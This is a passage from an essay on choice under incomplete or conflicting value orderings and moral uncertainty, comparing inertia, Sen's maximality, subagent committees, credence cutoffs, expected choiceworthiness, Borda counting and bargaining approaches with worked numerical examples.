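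But the rule also blocks some sequences that would be improvements. Suppose that paying off Anna's debts from the family savings would gain 3 by need and lose 1 by desert, while paying off Beth's would lose 1 by need and gain 3 by desert. If the offers come separately, the inertia rule requires the father to refuse both, because each is a loss by one standard. Together, though, the payments would gain 2 by each standard. The table compares the inertia rule, applied to one offer at a time, with Sen's rule, applied to whole plans.

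| Plan | Need | Desert | Inertia rule, one offer at a time | Sen's rule, whole plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | required | forbidden |
| Pay Anna's debts only | 3 | −1 | forbidden | permitted |
| Pay Beth's debts only | −1 | 3 | forbidden | permitted |
| Pay both | 2 | 2 | forbidden | permitted |

The inertia rule requires the father to refuse both offers, which is the only plan that another plan beats by both standards. In Lederman's example, a coin toss decides which one of two such trades the agent gets. The father, however, would make both payments, so his gain is certain and doesn't depend on how he should evaluate gambles.

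Sen's rule doesn't guarantee the gain if the father applies it to each offer separately. Each payment is then optional, so he may still refuse both, though the rule never requires him to.

A defender of inertia could apply that rule to whole plans too. If the default plan is to refuse both offers, paying both debts is the only plan that is better by both standards, so the rule requires the father to pay them. But he has to foresee the second offer and commit himself before accepting the first. Once he has paid Anna's debts, his position is (3, −1). If that becomes the new default, paying Beth's debts is one point worse by need, so the rule forbids it.

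The second offer may also be uncertain. If Anna's offer comes first and Beth's follows with probability p, the plan to accept both has an expected score of 3 − p by need and 3p − 1 by desert. Both scores are positive when p is above one third. An inertia rule based on expected values would then let him adopt the plan, but he would end up worse off by desert if the second offer never came.

### Committees in which every member has a veto

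Researchers who model artificial agents have discussed the same problem in terms of committees. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth describes an agent that prefers whichever pizza topping it already has, pepperoni or mushroom. No single utility function can represent this preference, but a committee of two can. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, and the committee accepts a swap only if neither member loses by it. The committee prefers either topping to plain cheese, and both toppings to just one, but it never exchanges one topping for the other.

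Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any cycle-free ranking of finitely many options. The smallest number of members needed is the ranking's order dimension. It is two for both the pizzas and the five-option example, even though the agent in the latter started with three orderings. Wentworth interprets a gap in the ranking as a wish to keep what one has, so his committees follow the inertia rule. He concluded in 2019 that such an agent need not be wasting anything.

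He retracted that in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, after Nate Soares persuaded him it was wrong. In the new example, John and David share a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least, but they disagree about anchovy.

| Topping | Utility for John | Utility for David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
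| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Before they know what offers will come, they could agree to give up these vetoes. Each would then sometimes accept a topping he likes less in return for the other doing the same.

A simplified version shows when this works. Suppose the two start with either mushroom or anchovy and then receive one offer. If they have mushroom, they can swap it for anchovy, and if they have anchovy, they can swap it for pepperoni. The table gives each person's expected utility.

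| Chance of starting with anchovy | What happens to the vetoes | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | both keep them | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 | both give them up | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3/4 | both keep them | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3/4 | both give them up | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 3/4 | John gives his up, David gives his up with probability 1/3 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

When the two starting points are equally likely, David and John both gain if both give up their vetoes. When anchovy is more likely, David would have to give up anchovy too often, and he would refuse the deal. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. In the last row, David gives up his veto just often enough to keep the chance of ending with anchovy at three quarters. The only overall change is that the one-in-four chance of mushroom becomes a one-in-four chance of pepperoni, which both prefer, so we can call it an improvement without comparing David's utility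 with John's.

According to Wentworth and Lorell, such a deal is possible whenever one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both. A-plus, A and B fit this description, as do A, C and B in the five-option example. Every member of a committee that requires unanimity for each swap therefore has a reason to drop that requirement. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the members will make deals until the committee acts on a single complete ranking.

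They present this as a sketch and admit several weaknesses. The members ignore the future when they vote on a swap but consider it when they make the deal. The argument also assumes that the members agree on how likely each offer is. If David and John disagreed about those odds, there might be no probabilities that both would accept, although they might then find other deals, such as bets.

Petersen denies that gaps in a ranking lead an agent into plans worse than others it could have followed. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has the agent compare whole plans. When the ranking is transitive, the rule permits a plan only if it is maximal among those still available and no other such plan was better at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never adopts a plan worse than another available one, and he extends the result to many decisions under uncertainty. In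 the pizza case with equal chances, such an agent would not adopt a policy of vetoing both swaps, because accepting both has a higher expected utility for John and for David.

For options that the agent did not foresee, Petersen adds a rule against taking anything worse than what the agent knowingly passed up. An agent who gave up A-plus for B must then refuse A, as if it had come to prefer B. If this happened often enough, the agent's past choices might fill every gap in its ranking. Petersen proves a limit on this process, but the proof assumes that if x is comparable with y, and y with z, then x is comparable with z. This assumption fails whenever two unranked options are both better than a third. A and B in the five-option example are both better than doing nothing, and both haystacks are better than starvation, so the proof does not cover either case.

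In a later exchange, Wentworth objected that Petersen's agent merely completes its preferences at the start, because it acts as if it had a complete ranking once it has picked a plan. Petersen replied that the agent might pick differently if it faced the same menu again, so the first pick does not reveal a preference. He added that a committee of bargaining members differs from a single agent whose ranking has gaps. When two options are unranked, Wentworth's committee keeps what it has, as the inertia rule requires, while Petersen's agent may take either, as Sen's rule permits.

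The father is a single agent, so no bargaining can take place between his standards. But if he expects many offers like the two debts, he can compare the policy of accepting them all with the policy of refusing each one that is worse by at least one standard. When accepting them all has the higher expected score by both need and desert, the intersection ranks that policy higher, which gives him a reason to stop requiring that each offer be better by both standards.

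## Relaxing the demand: fewer orderings, or weights on them

If the father no longer requires every standard to support each payment, he can drop some orderings and require only the rest to agree, or he can keep them all and weigh them against one another.

### Public scrutiny

Dropping an ordering helps only if the agent drops the right one. In the five-option example, an agent who drops v3 still can't rank A, B and D, because v1 and v2 put them in opposite orders. Dropping v1 makes B the best option, while dropping both v2 and v3 makes A the best. An agent who is free to choose what to drop can therefore get either answer, so he needs a test for dropping orderings that doesn't depend on which answer he would like.

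In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Amartya Sen tests a view by asking whether the reasons for it survive open public scrutiny, in which anybody, including people from other societies, may challenge them. *Individual judgments and social choice in Sen's idea of justice and democracy* (Gilardone and Baujard, 2013) connects this test with Sen's idea that a judgment depends on the position of the person making it. For example, how large the moon looks beside the sun depends on whether the viewer is on Earth or in space. Anyone in the same place would see the same thing, so the difference isn't one of taste. Sen also treats a person's eyesight, language and ability to count as parts of a position. Gilardone and Baujard expect people's judgments to move closer together when public debate takes these positions into account.

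Scrutiny can remove an ordering that depends on a factual mistake or ignores the people it affects. Defences of slavery have usually done both, and slaves could have pointed this out if they had been consulted. Scrutiny can also remove v4, the reversal of v1, if v4 stands for giving money to whichever daughter needs it less, because it is hard to think of a reason for doing so that a stranger would take seriously.

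It can't remove conflicting views that have good reasons behind them. In Sen's example, three children claim one flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla made it. Sen thinks all three claims are serious and that impartial people may still disagree about which should win. Need, desert and equality would likewise remain, as would both theories about the footbridge.

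Gilardone and Baujard describe public reasoning as central to Sen's work but vague, and think Sen needs a better account of the communication that changes people's judgments. The test is even vaguer for someone deciding alone. The father can't hold a public debate before he writes a cheque, and a critic he imagines knows nothing he doesn't. He can at least rely on debates other people have already had.

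### A credence cutoff

An agent can apply a different test in private by dropping every theory in which she has less than, say, 5 per cent credence. Suppose she has 6 per cent credence in a theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences, so the theory keeps its veto. She then learns that it has two versions, which disagree about whether a misleading silence is a lie, and she divides her credence equally between them. At 3 per cent each, both versions are dropped and the veto is lost, although she is just as confident as before that lying is always wrong.

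MacAskill and colleagues raise the same problem for My Favourite Theory, the rule of following whichever theory has the highest credence. In their example, a woman has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. She should kill under this rule. If she divides utilitarianism into two versions and gives each 30 per cent, she should not kill under the rule, although both versions favour killing.

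Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed counting two theories as versions of the same one only if the agent is certain that she will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this leaves people with very little credence in any one theory. They imagine someone with 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 98 per cent in prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much extra weight, so she divides the 98 per cent equally among 98 versions that differ only in rare cases. Under My Favourite Theory, she should then follow utilitarianism, because each version of prioritarianism has only 1 per cent. A 5 per cent cutoff would remove all 99 theories. With no orderings left, every option is trivially at least as good as every other on all of them, so she may do anything.

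If the agent keeps the most credible theories until their credences add up to 95 per cent, the result still depends on how she divides them. Suppose the credences are 50, 39, 6 and 5 per cent, so she keeps the top three. If she splits the 6 per cent theory into two equally credible versions, the 5 per cent theory moves into third place and gains a veto. Any cutoff applied to theories one at a time has this weakness, because any theory can be divided into versions that each fall below it.

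The agent can avoid the problem by applying the cutoff to comparisons. For each pair, she adds up her credence in all the orderings that rank y above x, and counts x as at least as good as y unless the total reaches 5 per cent. Dividing a theory into versions that agree about x and y leaves this total unchanged. But the resulting ranking may not be transitive:

| Credence | Order, from best to worst |
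|---|---|
| 94% | x, y, z |
| 3% | y, z, x |
| 3% | z, x, y |

She has only 3 per cent credence against ranking x above y, and only 3 per cent against ranking y above z. But she has 6 per cent against ranking x above z, so x and z are unranked.

The ranking can contain a cycle. Suppose she has 88 per cent credence in a theory that ranks the three options equally, and 4 per cent in each of the three orders in the table. Then she has 8 per cent credence that x is better than y and only 4 per cent that y is better than x, so x counts as better. Likewise, y counts as better than z, and z as better than x. None of the three is maximal, so even Sen's rule permits none of them.

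If the orderings contain no ties, cycles are only a remote danger. Every ordering must reverse at least one step of a cycle, so if we take the credence in the orderings that reverse each step and add it up across the steps, the total is at least 100 per cent. If that credence is less than 5 per cent for each step, the cycle must have more than twenty steps.

Another possible test excludes theories that the agent knows to be false, even if she gives them some credence. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, considers this test as a way to keep extreme theories from dominating decisions, and concludes that it removes too few of them. Baker denies that anyone knows all absolute bans to be mistaken, so a theory that absolutely forbids lying, for instance, could still prevent agreement.

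### Weights instead of vetoes

The other approach is to keep every ordering but limit the influence of each. One rule chooses the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the sum of its scores weighted by credence. A second rule, the Borda count from voting theory, gives an option one point for every option below it on each ordering and weights these points by credence. A third rule chooses the option whose worst score is highest. The table applies these rules and My Favourite Theory to v1, v2 and v3.

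| Rule | Information needed | Equal credences | 60% in v1, 20% in each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Credences, and gaps between scores on a common scale | B | A |
| Borda count | Credences, and the order of the options | B | A |
| Highest worst score | Score levels on a common scale | D | D |
| My Favourite Theory | The most credible ordering and its best option | No single favourite | A |

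With equal credences, B has an expected score of 4, against 3.33 for A and 3 for D. B also wins the Borda count with 9 points, against 8 each for A and D. When v1 has 60 per cent of the credence, A's expected score rises to 4.4 and B's falls to 3.2. In the weighted Borda count, A gets 3.2 points, D 2.4 and B 2.2.

#### Scales and extreme theories

MacAskill and colleagues favour expected choiceworthiness whenever the agent has the information the rule requires. It is the only one of the four rules that takes into account both how likely each theory is and how much is at stake according to that theory, which is why Susan should split her vial under this rule.

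But it depends on a scale the agent may not have. In the last column of the table, A wins. If each point on v2 were worth a thousand times as much, B would win by about 1,202 to 404.

Even two closely related theories may have no fixed exchange rate. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with a prioritarian theory that values a life at the square root of its length. A drug would give each of two people nine more years. Both theories hold that saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one, so one might match their scales by treating the value of saving one person as equal on both. If both people are 16, saving one is worth 9 on the utilitarian theory and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian theory, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. But if both are 64, saving one is still worth 9 on the utilitarian theory and only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on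 the prioritarian theory, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units.

Even on a common scale, extreme theories can dominate the choice. Suppose the agent has a credence of 1 in 100,000 in an ordering that gives doing nothing a score of a million and every other option zero. Doing nothing then has an expected score of 10, well ahead of both A and B. Under expected choiceworthiness, unlike under the inertia rule, this ordering keeps the agent at N only if the stakes are high enough, but nothing limits how high they can be.

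Baker adds that for any moral theory, there is another with the same rankings and explanations, but on which everything matters far more. The usual arguments for or against a theory don't help us decide between the two. Adding the second theory doesn't change the intersection, because it orders the options identically, but it can change an option's expected score enormously.

One response is to limit how much the stakes can count. Baker tries a formula that converts choiceworthiness into a number that never exceeds 100. Suppose one theory has 49 per cent credence and 100,000 at stake, while a rival has 51 per cent and 10,000 at stake. The formula turns both stakes into roughly 100, so the rival wins, which Baker finds intuitively wrong. Giving every theory's scores the same variance also stops extreme theories from dominating, but Baker objects that it makes the rule insensitive to the stakes.

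#### Order alone

MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda count when theories only rank the options. They illustrate its advantage over My Favourite Theory with the case of Julia, a judge who is very confident that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him.

| Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| 34% | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
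| 31% | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

Under My Favourite Theory, she should convict, although conviction is the worst option according to theories that together have 65 per cent of her credence. If each percentage point of credence counts as one vote, the Borda count gives a retrial 134 points, acquittal 96 and conviction 70.

The Borda count does not reflect how far apart the options are. In Susan's case, all three options tie because her two views rank them in opposite orders. Adding options that nobody would choose can change the winner. Suppose the five-option menu also included two slightly worse versions of A, scoring 5.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 5.4, 1.4, 1.4. With equal credences, A would now win with 14 points to B's 13. Each inferior version adds three points to A's total but only two to B's, since both versions rank above B on v1.

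My Favourite Theory needs less information than the other rules, but it ignores every theory except one. Gustafsson, who had defended the rule, found in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) that it also sometimes prescribes a series of choices with a lower expected moral value than the opposite choices would have.

The rule of choosing the option with the highest worst score, which cautious agents in decision theory apply to uncertain facts, does not use credences. If the agent admitted v4 with a credence of even 1 per cent, the worst scores would be −6 for A, −2 for B, −5 for C, −3 for D and 0 for N, so she would do nothing.

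### Bargaining between theories

In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, the theories become parties to a negotiation. We can picture a representative for each theory, who wants the option that the theory ranks highest. If the talks fail, the result is the disagreement point, d. A formula based on John Nash's work selects the option a that maximises the product of

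(uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(d))^pᵢ

over all the theories, where uᵢ(a) is the score of a on theory i and pᵢ is the agent's credence in that theory. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by a thousand multiplies every option's product by the same amount, so the result doesn't change. The rule therefore needs no common scale, and an improbable theory can't dominate by raising its stakes.

The default, d, now serves as the disagreement point. An option is a candidate only if it is at least as good as d on every theory, which the inertia rule also requires for a move away from d. The table shows the product of the gains from A, B and D when the three orderings have equal credence and lotteries are not available. It omits the exponents because they are all one third and don't affect the ranking.

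| Disagreement point | A | B | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, scoring 0, 0, 0 | 24 | 48 | 27 | B |
| D, scoring 3, 3, 3 | excluded | excluded | 0 | D |
| The lowest score of A, B and D on each ordering: 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | D |

If the talks start from N, they end at B. If they start from D, they never leave it, as under the inertia rule.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several disagreement points, including doing nothing, the lowest score available on each theory, and a lottery that gives each theory its favourite option with a probability equal to the agent's credence in that theory. They point out that the negotiation is only a metaphor, so no fact about what would happen if it failed can settle which disagreement point is right.

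Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also allow agreements on lotteries. With D as the disagreement point, the representatives could then agree on the lottery between A and B that beats D on all three orderings. But in the model, splitting a donation is then exactly as good as tossing a suitably weighted coin for the whole sum, at least when the value of a donation is proportional to its size. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin.

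Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, use a disagreement point that doesn't depend on the status quo. Each theory's representative owns a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory, and spends it as the theory recommends unless the representatives make a deal. If the father had 60 per cent credence in need and 40 per cent in desert, he would give Anna £18,000 and Beth £12,000.

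In one of their examples, Jane has equal credence in a theory that favours creating more happy people and a theory that opposes having children. If each representative spent half of her money, one would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, and the two would cancel out. Both theories give some value to preventing malaria. With f, c and m as the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the product to maximise is

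(10f − 10c + 3m) × (−10f + 10c + 3m).

It is 0 when f and c are both one half, and 9 when all the money goes to malaria, so the representatives agree on malaria. But Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that a proportional split gives no guidance about whether to push a man off a footbridge, so they treat indivisible choices separately.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to compromise with a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so no lottery takes place. The lottery the delegates expect if they make no deals acts as a disagreement point.

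In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40 per cent credence in a theory on which only human welfare matters and pork pie is the best choice. The other 60 per cent is divided among three theories that forbid pork, one of which, with 10 per cent, also forbids clams. Under My Favourite Theory she would choose the pie, while the option most likely to be permissible is linguine with clams. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on lentil curry, which few delegates would choose first but none strongly opposes.

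Bargaining also has trouble with choices that come one at a time, much as the inertia rule did with the two debts. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give money either to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory. The table shows each theory's score for each combination, with the utilitarian score first.

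| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the representatives bargain over both choices at once, and the disagreement point is each theory's lowest score among the undominated options, they agree to let two die and reduce the risk of extinction. If they bargain over each choice separately, Jenny must toss a coin for each, and may end up killing someone and supporting homeless people, which is worse than the compromise according to both theories. Newberry and Ord's parliament has the same problem. Putting every decision in a person's life to a single vote would solve it, but nobody could work out the result.

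Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining is worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves the question open.

### Agreement first, weights second

A mixed rule uses the intersection where it ranks the options and a weighing rule where it doesn't. The agent first rules out every option that is worse than another in the intersection, then weighs the rest. In the five-option example, she rules out C and N and weighs A, B and D.

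Expected choiceworthiness gives the same choice with or without the first step, provided that every admissible ordering has some credence and that each ordering's weight is the same for every option, which it isn't in the burning hospital. If x is better than y in the intersection, x scores at least as high as y on every ordering and higher on at least one, so x has the higher weighted total and y can't be chosen.

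The first step is still useful because it shows how much the agent can decide without weights. She needs neither credences nor a common scale to reject doing nothing. If she has a common scale, gives v1 credence w, and divides the rest equally between v2 and v3, A's expected score is 2 + 4w and B's is 5 − 3w. A scores higher if w is above three sevenths, or about 43 per cent, so she can choose between A and B without exact credences.

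The Borda count never chooses an option that is worse than another in the intersection either, again provided every ordering has some credence. If x is at least as good as y on an ordering, every option below y is also below x. Where x is strictly better, y is below x too, so x gets more points.

Here the first step can change the result by removing options that affect the count. For example, it removes the two inferior versions of A, and B wins again. But options that remain after the first step can still change the winner. If the agent could also choose options scoring (2.5, 7, 1) and (2.6, 6.9, 0.9), the intersection would rank neither below any other option. With equal credences, D would then win with 7 points, one more than B.

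The first step matters more for other rules. Suppose an option scored 3 on v1 and 4 on both v2 and v3. It would be better than D in the intersection, but its worst score would also be 3, so the rule of the highest worst score would permit either. My Favourite Theory also permits the worse of two options when the favourite theory ranks them equally and a less credible theory doesn't. Gustafsson and Torpman avoid this by consulting the next most credible theory. A credence cutoff also permits the worse option if the only theory that separates the two falls below the cutoff.

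If some available option is a gain on every theory, Nash's formula never selects an option that is worse in the intersection. If there is no such option, the formula may fail to rule out a worse one. Suppose the father's default is to leave the money in the account that fees will empty. An equal split then brings no gain on the barest standard of equality, so the product is zero whether he splits the money or leaves it there. He needs the intersection to rule out leaving it there.

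Once the agent uses weights to settle unranked pairs, a single ordering no longer has a veto. An agent whose default is D will leave it for A or B if she maximizes expected choiceworthiness, but will stay if she picks the option with the highest worst score. A more cautious mixture would keep the inertia rule and use weights only to choose among the moves it permits. An agent who starts at N with equal credences would then choose B by expected choiceworthiness, but one who starts at D would have to stay. This mixture suits the father's trustee, who can weigh the permitted improvements without overriding the person who chose the default.
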